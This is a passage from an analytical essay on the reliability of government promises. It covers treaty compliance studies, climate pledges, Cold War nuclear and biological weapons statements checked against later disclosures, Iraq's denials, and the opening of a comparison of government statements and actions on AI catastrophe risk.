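Treaties are more formal commitments than communiqués. Over a decade, Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) collected every quantitative study of whether treaties achieve their aims. They searched 24,096 records, found 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary by team members Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

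Outside trade and finance, the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. These studies measured whether treaties changed governments' conduct. Even if inspections don't change conduct, they could help outsiders decide whether to rely on a government by showing quickly if it cheats.

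Enforcement may not cause all of the success associated with it, because governments choose which treaties include penalties and may accept them mostly where they expect to comply. An average of "no effect" also does not mean that governments broke these treaties. A country with no whaling fleet can fully obey a whaling ban without changing anything it does, and some subjects had too few good studies for an effect to show.

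According to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, treaties' effects were largest around signing. Studies that measured from the date of ratification found much smaller effects, and those that measured from the date a treaty took legal force found none. Hoffman's team concluded that treaties work by socialising governments during negotiation, and that the law adds little. But the same timing would appear if governments signed just as they were changing course for other reasons.

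### When high compliance means little

That second possibility is the main reason for caution about all these base rates. Some scholars had noticed that states comply with most treaties, though few treaties contain penalties, and inferred that enforcement hardly matters. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that most treaties require very little of states. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, and argued that deep treaties need penalties because cheating on them is more tempting.

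A high compliance rate can overstate how much a treaty changes what governments do. Suppose 100 governments consider a treaty to limit a pollutant. Sixty are already below the limit and plan to stay there, and 54 of these sign. The other 40 are above it, and six of them sign. One of those six then cuts its pollution because of the treaty, and the other five do nothing. Compliance among the signatories is 55 out of 60, or 92%, although the treaty changed the behavior of only one government.

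Now suppose the limit is so strict that only ten governments already meet it. All ten sign, along with 40 others, of which 25 make the cuts and 15 fail. Compliance falls to 35 out of 50, or 70%, but the treaty has changed what 25 governments do. Ranking the two treaties by compliance would still put this one below the first, which had no effect.

Although the treaty is useless, a signature is still evidence of what a government plans to do. In the example, 90% of the governments that planned to stay below the limit signed, compared with only 15% of the others, so a signature has a likelihood ratio of six. An outsider with no other information who saw a government sign would raise their estimate of the chance that it planned to stay below the limit from 60% to 90%. This forecast is good as long as circumstances stay the same. If a change in prices made the pollutant very profitable, nobody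 would know how many of the 54 governments that had planned to stay below the limit and signed would still hold back, because they had never had to give anything up to do so.

Jana von Stein argued in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that governments tend to join treaties they are already inclined to follow. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, under which a country agrees not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that countries that accepted the article imposed fewer restrictions than those that had not. Von Stein replied that the countries that accepted it were already inclined to keep payments open. Once she accounted for this, the commitment itself seemed to restrain governments very little.

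Simmons replied later that year in a paper with Daniel Hopkins. They paired countries that had accepted the article with similar countries that had not, and still found that accepting it made restrictions less likely. Their method can account only for differences that researchers have measured, and political will is hard to measure. Von Stein's method tries to correct for unmeasured differences as well, but it depends on stronger statistical assumptions. It is therefore still debatable whether this commitment constrained any government, even though it concerns money, where records are good and Hoffman's team found treaties most effective.

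Selection can bias the measured rate at which governments keep commitments in either direction. The rate is too high when governments promise only what is easy, as at G7 summits, and too low when attackers target weak alliances. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove either bias.

### Climate pledges

Climate change is the one global danger on which nearly every state has made public, dated, numerical promises. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments aim to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. Each must submit its own plan for cutting emissions and renew it every five years. A government must take steps towards its target, but it has no duty to meet it and faces no penalty for missing it.

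Whether climate change is an existential danger is disputed. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in 2018 that the world faced "a direct existential threat", and Biden used similar language as president. Leaders of low-lying island states use the word almost literally, but they are referring to the survival of their countries rather than of humanity. Trump told the UN General Assembly in 2025 that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world".

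Researchers also disagree, but over a much smaller range. *Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp and colleagues, argues that scientists have badly neglected the chance that climate change could cause worldwide collapse or extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next century at about one in a thousand, a hundredth of his estimate for AI. On Ord's view, most official language overstates the existential danger in the strict sense, but not the case for cutting emissions.

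Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what governments have promised with what they are doing. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post, reprints UNEP's summary of the October 2026 report. UNEP now considers it too late to avoid a substantial breach of 1.5°C. On the best path still available, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then come back down by 2100. That path requires cutting emissions to 45% below their 2025 level by 2035. If every government fully carried out its new plan, the cut would be 11 to 15%, at most a third of what is required.

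Existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, and full delivery of governments' pledges to 2.6°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) called this a "chasm between rhetoric and action". But most of the gap seems to be between governments' own pledges and the goal they adopted together. Their policies would lead to only 0.2°C more warming than their pledges, while their pledges would overshoot the joint goal by at least 0.6°C. The national pledges are therefore fairly close to where the world is heading, unlike the joint goal.

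A government can sincerely want to keep warming below 2°C even if its own plans fall short, because the goal is shared and it can hope that others will do most of the cutting. The small gap between pledges and policies may reflect shallow promising rather than honesty about plans, since a government that pledges roughly what it already intends to do is unlikely to miss by much. The temperature estimates also depend on what modellers assume about the decades after 2035, which most of the plans do not cover.

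The gap between pledges and policies also changes over time. UNEP's previous edition, *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), estimated warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments fully delivered their pledges, and again 2.8°C under existing policies. UNEP expected the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to add about 0.1°C to the pledge figure, so one change of president had about as large an effect as all the new plans that year. Sometimes governments cannot agree on a text at all. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes how they failed to agree on a joint pact at the November 2026 climate talks in Turkey.

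Long-range promises deserve less trust than these near-term plans. Joeri Rogelj and colleagues (2023) examined 35 targets for reaching net zero, the point at which a country removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits. They asked whether each target was legally binding, whether a credible plan supported it, and whether current policies would reduce emissions over the next decade. They rated their confidence in about 90% of the targets as less than high. Outsiders can apply all three tests on the day a government makes its promise, without waiting until 2050 to see whether it is kept.

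David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg (2022) asked 829 diplomats and scientists who work on climate policy how ambitious each pledge was and how likely the government was to honour it. The experts rated the ambitious pledges, Europe's above all, as more credible, whereas they should have trusted the modest ones most if governments kept only easy promises. The quality and stability of a country's political institutions seemed to explain most of the difference. This is a counterweight to Downs and his colleagues, since it suggests that some governments promise more because they can deliver more. But the survey measured only what well-informed people expect, and the experts may simply have thought well of Europe and rated it higher on both questions.

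### Which promises are most alike

The table shows the main results. The percentages are based on different rules, so a ten-point difference between two rows means very little.

| Promise | What researchers counted | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances, 1816–1945 | Commitments that a war called on | The state fought or stayed neutral as promised | 74.5% |
| Alliances, 1816–2003 | The same | The same, with a threshold for joining a war | 50% |
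| Defence pacts after 1945 | 43 cases | The same | 14% |
| Alliances over 200 years, newest estimate | Alliances that a war called on | Members fulfilled the treaty | About two-thirds |
| Election pledges | 8,547 pledges by parties that then governed | Kept at least partly | 59% |
| G7 promises, 2025–26 | 160 grades on 20 promises | Full marks, or half marks for partial compliance | 80% |
| Treaties outside trade and finance | 82 studies, covering all subjects | The treaty had its intended effect | No average effect |
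| Climate plans for 2035 | Plans from about two-thirds of countries | Policies match pledges | Not yet due: 2.8°C against 2.6°C |

Statements that a danger is grave and that nations should cooperate on it most resemble the loosest G7 commitments. A government can score well on such a statement by holding a meeting, so a compliance rate of 80 or 90% is not reassuring.

A promise to give up a weapon, or to halt a dangerous AI project if others halt theirs, is much more like an alliance. The government has to act on it when keeping it requires a serious sacrifice and breaking it could bring a large advantage. Someone who knows nothing else about such a promise might reasonably start by assuming about a 50% chance that it will be kept, which is between the 41% for defence pacts and the two-thirds in the newest estimate.

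Two considerations support a lower starting figure. A government might be able to hide a forbidden programme, whereas an ally can't hide its failure to join a war, and easy opportunities to renege seem to be what makes allies unreliable. A promise with no penalty attached also belongs with the treaties that had no measurable effect. A promise to continue existing restraint deserves a higher starting figure, since parties kept 89% of their pledges to leave things unchanged, though probably few of those pledges were as tempting to break as a promise not to build a decisive weapon.

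## Nuclear and biological weapons: statements checked against later disclosures

Governments' past statements about nuclear and biological weapons are the closest precedents for a promise not to build a decisive weapon. There are too few for a useful base rate, but in several cases defectors, archives, inspectors or a war later revealed what a government had been doing. In those cases, researchers can check whether the government's statement was true and whether its rivals believed it.

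| Statement | Was it true? | Did rivals believe it? | What settled the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union joins the ban on biological weapons, 1972 | No | Largely, at first | A defector in 1989, an admission in 1992 |
| Russia denies planning to invade Ukraine, 2021–22 | No | More in Berlin than in Washington | The invasion |
| United States gives up biological weapons, 1969 | Yes, with a small exception | Many Soviet officials did not | Nobody ever found a continuing programme |
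| Iraq denies having banned weapons, 2002–03 | Yes | Washington and London did not | Searches before and after the invasion |
| Soviet Union pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, 1982 | Disputed | Mostly not | Nothing yet |
| China makes the same pledge, 1964 | Never broken | Opinions differ | Nothing yet |
| Gorbachev offers restraint, 1985–88 | Yes | Slowly | Inspections and withdrawals |

These cases are not a fair sample. People remember them because of what happened afterwards, and an exposed deception makes a better story than a kept promise. Most countries that joined the ban on biological weapons probably never wanted any, and historians have little reason to write about them. Deceptions that nobody has uncovered are also missing. The cases therefore show how statements mislead and how observers go wrong, but not how often either happens.

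### The Soviet Union and the ban on biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. American and Soviet negotiators left the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection out of the final text. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

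According to Leitenberg's (2014) written testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, just as it was coming to accept the Biological Weapons Convention. The aim was to use new genetic engineering techniques to make germs that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics. Part of the work went to Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian in name only. Together with the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, it ran 40 to 50 sites, including standby factories that could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents. Its stockpiles still held ordinary strains, and its bombs and sprayers could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, so the weapons mainly threatened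 Europe and China.

The Soviet signature was always weak evidence that the government would comply. Without inspections, a government that planned to cheat lost nothing by signing, so it could be expected to sign about as often as an honest one. But the lack of inspections did not show that anyone planned to cheat, because the United States had also agreed to omit them and went on to destroy its weapons.

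Very few Soviet officials knew that their government had signed the Biological Weapons Convention without intending to comply. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that the programme was more secret than the nuclear one because the treaty was about to make it illegal. Working on it required a special clearance, which hardly any civilian officials or military officers had at the time of the decision. Even Biopreparat's managers did not learn how the leadership made its choices. Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, one directorate of the General Staff (the military high command), and officials of the commission that oversaw the arms industry. Most of the diplomats who defended the treaty abroad were therefore probably sincere, and a foreign counterpart could have correctly judged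 them honest while being mistaken about Soviet compliance.

The secret nearly came out in 1979, when anthrax killed scores of people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence analysts said in 1980 that the cause was military, but some allies and independent experts thought their evidence was thin (Los Angeles Times, 1992). They had good reasons for doubt. The same agencies also made accusations about toxins called "yellow rain" that turned out to be unsubstantiated, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents. Outsiders did not know how much anthrax had escaped or whether it had killed 60 people or nearly 1,000, and the Soviet government would not let investigators into the city.

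In 1988 a Soviet scientist, Pyotr Burgasov, took autopsy records and photographs to the United States and persuaded many Western scientists that contaminated meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak. The records looked like the result of an investigation, but the Soviet government, itself under suspicion, had chosen which ones to show. Even these records contained oddities, according to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*. Some victims had swollen lungs, as if they had breathed in the germs, and most were adult men. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* describes how international experts later disproved the official account by examining tissue samples that local pathologists had kept.

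The director of one of the main Soviet biological weapons laboratories defected to Britain in 1989, and the following year the American and British ambassadors confronted the Soviet foreign ministry with what their governments had learned. Kremlin papers published by the National Security Archive date this protest to 14 May 1990, though Leitenberg puts it in March. On 15 May Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent a letter about the biological weapons programme to Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The archive considers Gorbachev's role before that letter unclear. Leitenberg is more certain that Gorbachev already knew about the programme, and notes that Politburo papers had mentioned it since November 1986, under the name "Special Problems".

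After the letter, at least, Gorbachev could not claim that he did not know about the programme. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied to President George H. W. Bush, Margaret Thatcher and the American secretary of state that it existed. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reports that the top leadership was privately debating the cover-up. Gorbachev may not have been able to end the programme even if he had wanted to. Leitenberg writes that Gorbachev's officers habitually lied to him, and that by then he was losing control of the country and relying on hardliners for support.

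In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed and that military researchers had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. The Biological Weapons Convention had by then been in force for 17 years. His admission was true, but he did not keep his promises to abolish the programme and dismiss the officers who had run it. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Scientific American reports that the military hid what remained of the programme from civilian leaders. Under Vladimir Putin, officials went back to saying that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

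### Russia before the invasion of Ukraine

The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons programme inside laboratories, but the army Russia massed on Ukraine's borders in the winter of 2021–22 was visible to commercial satellites. Russia could therefore deceive only about the army's purpose. Russian officials said repeatedly that they had no plans to invade, but Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

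On 3 January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also called avoiding war between nuclear-armed states one of their foremost responsibilities. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the invasion did not strictly contradict the declaration. But three days into the war, Putin announced a higher state of alert for Russia's nuclear forces. He could sincerely believe, as the other four leaders could, that a nuclear war would be a disaster and still use other countries' fear of one to keep them from intervening. Outsiders could learn Russia's view of nuclear war from the declaration, but not what risks Russia would take.

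The American and British governments warned publicly that Russia would invade Ukraine, but most of Germany's leaders did not expect it. *Caught off guard* (Michaels, 2024) examines whether they could have known better. Foreign policy officials in Berlin told Michaels they had thought the high costs would deter Moscow. Some had discounted the American and British warnings because they did not know the sources behind them. On the day of the invasion, the finance minister, Christian Lindner, said that Putin had "exposed himself as a liar".

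But Putin had also said things that pointed towards war. The previous summer he had published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Five days before the invasion the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, said that anyone who took Putin at his word had no reason for optimism, and added, "I refuse doing that." Putin's statements to Russians were a better guide to what he would do than his statements to foreigners, as Vansittart had argued was true of Nazi Germany's leader.

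Michaels collected 325 articles and comments by outside experts, which researchers at four German institutes and four individual academics had published between November 2021 and the day before the invasion. From the relevant ones, she concluded that the experts had steadily given timely, accurate and convincing warnings. Several told her that the government had shown little interest in discussing the possibility of an invasion. Another study, based on selected work in English, found that many and perhaps most analysts had failed to foresee a large-scale invasion.

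The difference may come from whom each study counted. Michaels chose people who knew the subject deeply and were prominent in the public debate, and so found that good warnings were available, but not that the typical expert gave one. An official in Berlin would still have had to decide which experts to trust, and the German foreign intelligence service gave little help with that. It told a parliamentary committee on 16 February that Russia was ready to attack but that nobody had yet given the order, and its chief was in Kyiv when the war began.

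### The American renunciation of 1969

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons came with far more proof than most such announcements. The United States destroyed its stocks while American and foreign journalists watched, and it turned weapons buildings over to cancer research. In August 1972 four Soviet officials visited some of those buildings, and their leader, the health minister Boris Petrovsky, complained that the visit had been superficial.

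One exception emerged in 1975, when a Senate committee revealed that CIA officers had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders. The breach was serious, but it did not amount to a weapons programme.

Scientists in secret Soviet laboratories had to attend briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that American work on biological weapons was continuing and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. Some later told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had found this a crude appeal to patriotism. In one version of the story, the Americans had closed their military laboratories but moved the work to universities and private companies. Inspectors can count missiles, but they could not have disproved this claim by visiting former weapons plants, and they could not have searched every American biology department.

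The story that the Americans had not stopped their biological weapons programme was also useful to the people who repeated it. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind after Stalin and Khrushchev backed a false theory of heredity for decades, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He is supposed to have said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, had to defend his programme against officers who thought it pointless now that the country had so many nuclear missiles. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials, who saw the raw reports, must have known that the Americans had stopped. Military intelligence also routinely exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money from the Politburo.

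From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, which was truthful, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

Researchers disagree about how much harm this did, and one seems to have changed his mind. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that the false stories may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He relied on interviews with former officials and noted that Soviet intelligence never identified a site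 for the supposed American work. He found no mention of the operation in the Central Committee papers he had seen, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made around 1971.

### Iraq's denials

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors to check. Iraq issued one "full, final and complete" declaration after another, and the inspectors found each inadequate. It also obstructed their visits and did not admit until 1995 that it had once possessed biological weapons. By 2002, when Saddam Hussein again denied having any banned weapons, his government had a long record of deceiving inspectors.

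This time Iraq's denial was true. *Beware of Dog*, an essay in a student journal, recounts what outsiders could already have known. After more than 1,500 inspections, nuclear inspectors had reported in 1998 that they saw no remaining ability to make material for a bomb. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who defected in 1995, said that Saddam had ordered the destruction of all the weapons in 1991. But the biological inspectors wrote in 1999 that they had "no confidence" that Iraq had destroyed all its biological agents, because they could not find evidence for the quantities it claimed.

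Gaps in Iraq's accounts of its weapons were central to the case against it, and observers gave them too much weight. Iraq had destroyed many of its weapons without inspectors present, which would leave gaps just as hiding weapons would. The unravelling argument from game theory holds that honest governments will prove their honesty, so observers can infer that those who stay silent have something to hide. This works only if an honest government has the proof to show.

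Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who privately suspected that Iraq was hiding something. They found a few empty chemical munitions but no weapons. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone was 80% sure that the weapons existed, and inspectors had a 40% chance of missing a hidden arsenal during their months in the country. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, so that person's confidence should fall to about 62%. Staying at 80% would mean assuming that the inspectors were certain to miss any weapons, which would make the inspections pointless.

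By early 2003 Iraq was accepting nearly everything the inspectors asked for, including flights by American U-2 spy planes and the destruction of dozens of its Al Samoud 2 missiles. Giving up working missiles was strong evidence of cooperation, because it weakened Iraq's defences shortly before an invasion. When Blix and the head of the nuclear inspectors told the Security Council that Iraq was cooperating more, the American representative criticised them for failing at their task. Blix later wrote that "the UN and the world had succeeded in disarming Iraq without knowing it".

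*Beware of Dog* argues that Saddam failed to cooperate fully years earlier because he wanted Iran and his other enemies to think he might still have the weapons. Blix considered both this and pride possible explanations. If the first is right, Saddam told the Security Council that he had disarmed while acting in a way that would leave Iran unsure. The Americans judged him by his behaviour. That is usually wiser than trusting words, but here it misled them because, on that account, he was acting partly to deceive Iran.

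### Two pledges not to use nuclear weapons first

In the summer of 1982, Brezhnev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union was accepting "an obligation not to be the first to use nuclear weapons". He had also called nuclear war madness. According to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*, the "momentous riddle" at the heart of the Cold War was whether Soviet leaders would really start such a war and thought they could win it.

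Whether Brezhnev's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first was honest depends partly on what counts as first use. A government might launch an unprovoked first strike, pre-empt an attack it sees the enemy preparing, launch on warning once enemy missiles are in the air, or retaliate after they have landed. The last two are consistent with the pledge. Pre-emption would break it, because the first nuclear explosion would be on enemy territory, but Soviet officers tended to think of pre-emption as defence against an attack that had already begun.

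The best evidence comes from interviews by John Hines, a former American army officer who had studied Soviet strategy for the Pentagon. During and after the Soviet Union's collapse, he questioned retired Soviet generals, weapons designers and party officials. Their answers fill the second volume of *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), and Hines analysed them at greater length in his doctoral thesis.

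Much of what Soviet officers told Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, supports Brezhnev's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. They denied ever intending to start a nuclear exchange and said political leaders had been instructing the military not to do so since 1975. If so, Brezhnev was announcing a policy that was already seven years old. General Andrian Danilevich, who directed the writing of the General Staff's main work on strategy, described a 1972 exercise at which officers told Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, then asked him to press a button to launch a practice missile strike in return. Brezhnev went pale, his hand trembled, and he asked the defence minister several times whether this was definitely an exercise. By 1981, Danilevich said, the General Staff had concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic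 and would not even help its armies advance.

Other testimony casts doubt on the pledge. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for the deputy head of the General Staff, told Hines in 1993 that if Soviet forces had detected NATO preparing a nuclear launch, they would have wanted to strike first with nuclear weapons. He was confident they would have recognised the preparations. Danilevich said the Soviet Union had renounced pre-emption by 1980, but Viktor Surikov, a missile expert, said the General Staff never really accepted waiting to be hit before responding and went on planning to launch on warning, including warning that an attack was only being prepared. Hines concluded that pre-emption would have remained possible in a crisis, especially under weak political leaders.

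East German documents have led to the same dispute. After reunification, the German defence ministry studied records of exercises by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and reported that its forces had practised using nuclear weapons in surprise first strikes as well as in counterstrikes. The historian Beatrice Heuser read the same files and noticed that in every exercise NATO was the first to prepare for nuclear use. Hines agreed with Heuser. But even on her reading, the Warsaw Pact was rehearsing pre-emption, which in a real war would have required it to judge correctly whether NATO was about to fire. A false alarm would have been most likely in the early 1980s, which Batenin remembered as the tensest time since the Cuban missile crisis.

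The pledge also required little sacrifice from the Soviet Union. Its generals believed they could win a war in Europe with tanks and aircraft alone, so they wanted the war to stay non-nuclear. NATO relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first. A Soviet government with aggressive plans for Europe would have had as much reason to make the pledge as a peaceful one. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, when its army was much weaker than the Soviet army had been.

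The interviews deserve some caution. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) mentions the usual problems of faded and selective memory, and reports that the Pentagon official who had commissioned the study was not entirely satisfied with its findings. The men Hines questioned had just lost the Cold War and had reason to present themselves as defensive. Danilevich admitted to Hines and colleagues that the Soviet military had deliberately made its technology seem better than it was. More tellingly, Zilinskas noticed that the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear anywhere in the two volumes. Some of those interviewed must have known about the defector who had exposed the germ programme, but even those who talked frankly about nuclear war did not mention biological weapons.

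In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B told the CIA that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, but Hines found little sign that they did. By contrast, according to Burr and Savranskaya's account of the study, many American officials underestimated the chance of Soviet pre-emption. An official who took the pledge literally might have moved nuclear weapons in a crisis to show resolve, without realising that Soviet commanders could see the movement as a reason to fire.

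On the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China promised not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or in any circumstances. Its forces made this pledge easier to believe than the Soviet one. For decades China had at most a few hundred warheads and kept most of them apart from their missiles, so a sudden nuclear attack would have been hard to carry out. Its conventional forces were also weaker than either superpower's, so it gave up more by making the promise. But China was poor and had limited technology, and it might have ended up with a small, slow force whatever it had promised.

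Outsiders used to be able to check China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first against the forces it built, but they now have to rely more on the pledge itself. In 2021 researchers found about 300 new missile silos in satellite photographs of China's northern deserts. The US Defense Department estimated that China had more than 600 warheads by 2024, roughly three times its estimate for 2020, and expected more than 1,000 by 2030. China still repeats the pledge, and the build-up doesn't contradict it, because a government that feared losing its missiles in an American attack would want more of them and would want to be able to launch them quickly. But a government preparing to threaten first use would want the same things. China's conventional forces have also become much stronger, so it gives up less by making the pledge than it did in 1964.

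### Gorbachev's moratorium, inspections and troop cuts

In August 1985 Gorbachev made his first major gesture, stopping Soviet nuclear tests and inviting the United States to do the same. Ronald Reagan's administration called this propaganda, since the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests and could pause without losing much. The United States went on testing, but Gorbachev kept extending the halt until February 1987, so the Soviet Union gave up more than had first seemed likely. In 1986 he also let American scientists from a private group set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, so outsiders could check part of what he said.

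The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which Gorbachev and Reagan signed in December 1987, banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Each side let the other's inspectors into its missile bases and posted a permanent team outside one of the other's factories. Soviet governments had refused inspections of this kind for decades.

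The Soviet military lost more under the treaty than those numbers show. Batenin told Hines that the General Staff's plan for a European war depended on one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, which was accurate, hard to destroy and able to reach every target in Europe. In the spring of 1987 many officers thought everything the plan required was finally in place. By December Gorbachev had agreed to give up the missiles. Batenin said Gorbachev owned a copy of the three-volume work that described the strategy but had never read it. Few Americans could have known how much he was giving up, because the strategy was secret.

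When Soviet leaders began to describe their military doctrine as defensive in the late 1980s, sceptics still had arguments against the claim. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine* quoted Lenin, who had written that communists would be "not only fools but criminals" if they promised never to take the offensive. The quotation could not show whether Soviet policy had changed under Gorbachev, because Lenin had died more than sixty years earlier. A better argument was that the doctrine was only a statement, and the Soviet Union still had tank divisions in Eastern Europe.

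In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. NATO feared these divisions most, and foreign observers could watch them leave. According to reassurance theory, a hostile state would be unlikely to take such a large, risky step.

On Yarhi-Milo's account, Reagan was convinced by mid-1988, after the missile treaty but before the troop cuts, and the US intelligence agencies were convinced about a year later, when troop withdrawals had begun. The first offer in 1985 had persuaded almost nobody, and it took three to four years of visible concessions to persuade most of the government.

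People who trusted Gorbachev were right about missiles and tanks, but in 1990 and 1991 he denied to Bush and Thatcher that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. American inspectors were then working at Soviet missile bases under the INF Treaty, but they had no right to visit Biopreparat, the agency that ran much of the programme. A defector had already told the West what was going on there.

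## What governments say about AI catastrophe and what they do at home

Governments pass laws on AI, fund safety bodies, give those bodies powers or withhold them, and occasionally make decisions that hurt their own companies. These acts are harder to count than tank divisions leaving East Germany, but an outsider can still compare them with what the United States, Britain, the European Union and China have said since 2023 about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

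### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first joint statement was also the strongest. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration warning that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They committed to little beyond shared research and further meetings. Every country at the summit signed, including several that have since taken very different approaches, so an outsider could infer almost nothing from a signature about what a particular government would do.

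Some results did follow. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. An international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published its first full report on the risks in January 2025.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, twenty-seven countries and the EU made the harder promise to work out, in time for a summit in Paris, the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. China took part but did not sign. The signatories had not agreed on any thresholds by the time the Paris summit met in February 2025. Sixteen companies had also promised in Seoul to set their own thresholds and to hold back any model they could not keep below them. A 2025 commentary, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, called compliance with the companies' promises patchy worldwide and found that none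 of the Chinese companies that signed had fulfilled them.

About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which hardly touched on catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign. British officials said the text was too vague about global governance and did not address the harder questions of national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, objected to regulation itself. Signing the statement was a poor measure of a government's concern. At the time, Britain had one of the best-funded public AI safety institutes in the world, while China's new equivalent had no staff of its own.

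A year later, at the summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States joined China and more than 80 other countries in endorsing a declaration. It was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its measures were voluntary. That same week, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The two positions are compatible because the declaration did not establish any global governance. More governments signed as the declarations required less of them, much as G7 members score best on their loosest promises.

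### Four domestic records

The table applies the same measures to each government. The money and staff figures come from different years, so they show only rough scale.

| | Rules for the most powerful models | Safety body and its resources | What that body can compel | A decision with a price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary testing under an order of June 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation; up to $10 million in 2024, under its old name | Nothing | Export directive that took two models offline in June 2026 |
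| Britain | Law promised in 2024, no bill by the end of 2025 | AI Security Institute; about £66 million a year | Nothing | Several years of funding |
| European Union | AI Act, enforceable against these models since August 2026 | AI Office; about 125 staff in 2025, for the whole Act | Documents, access to models, fines, limits on sale | Formal investigations, reported as imminent |
| China | Registration and content rules since 2023 | CnAISDA; no staff or budget of its own in mid-2025 | Nothing, though the internet regulator can block a service | Checks before public release |

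### The United States does more than it says

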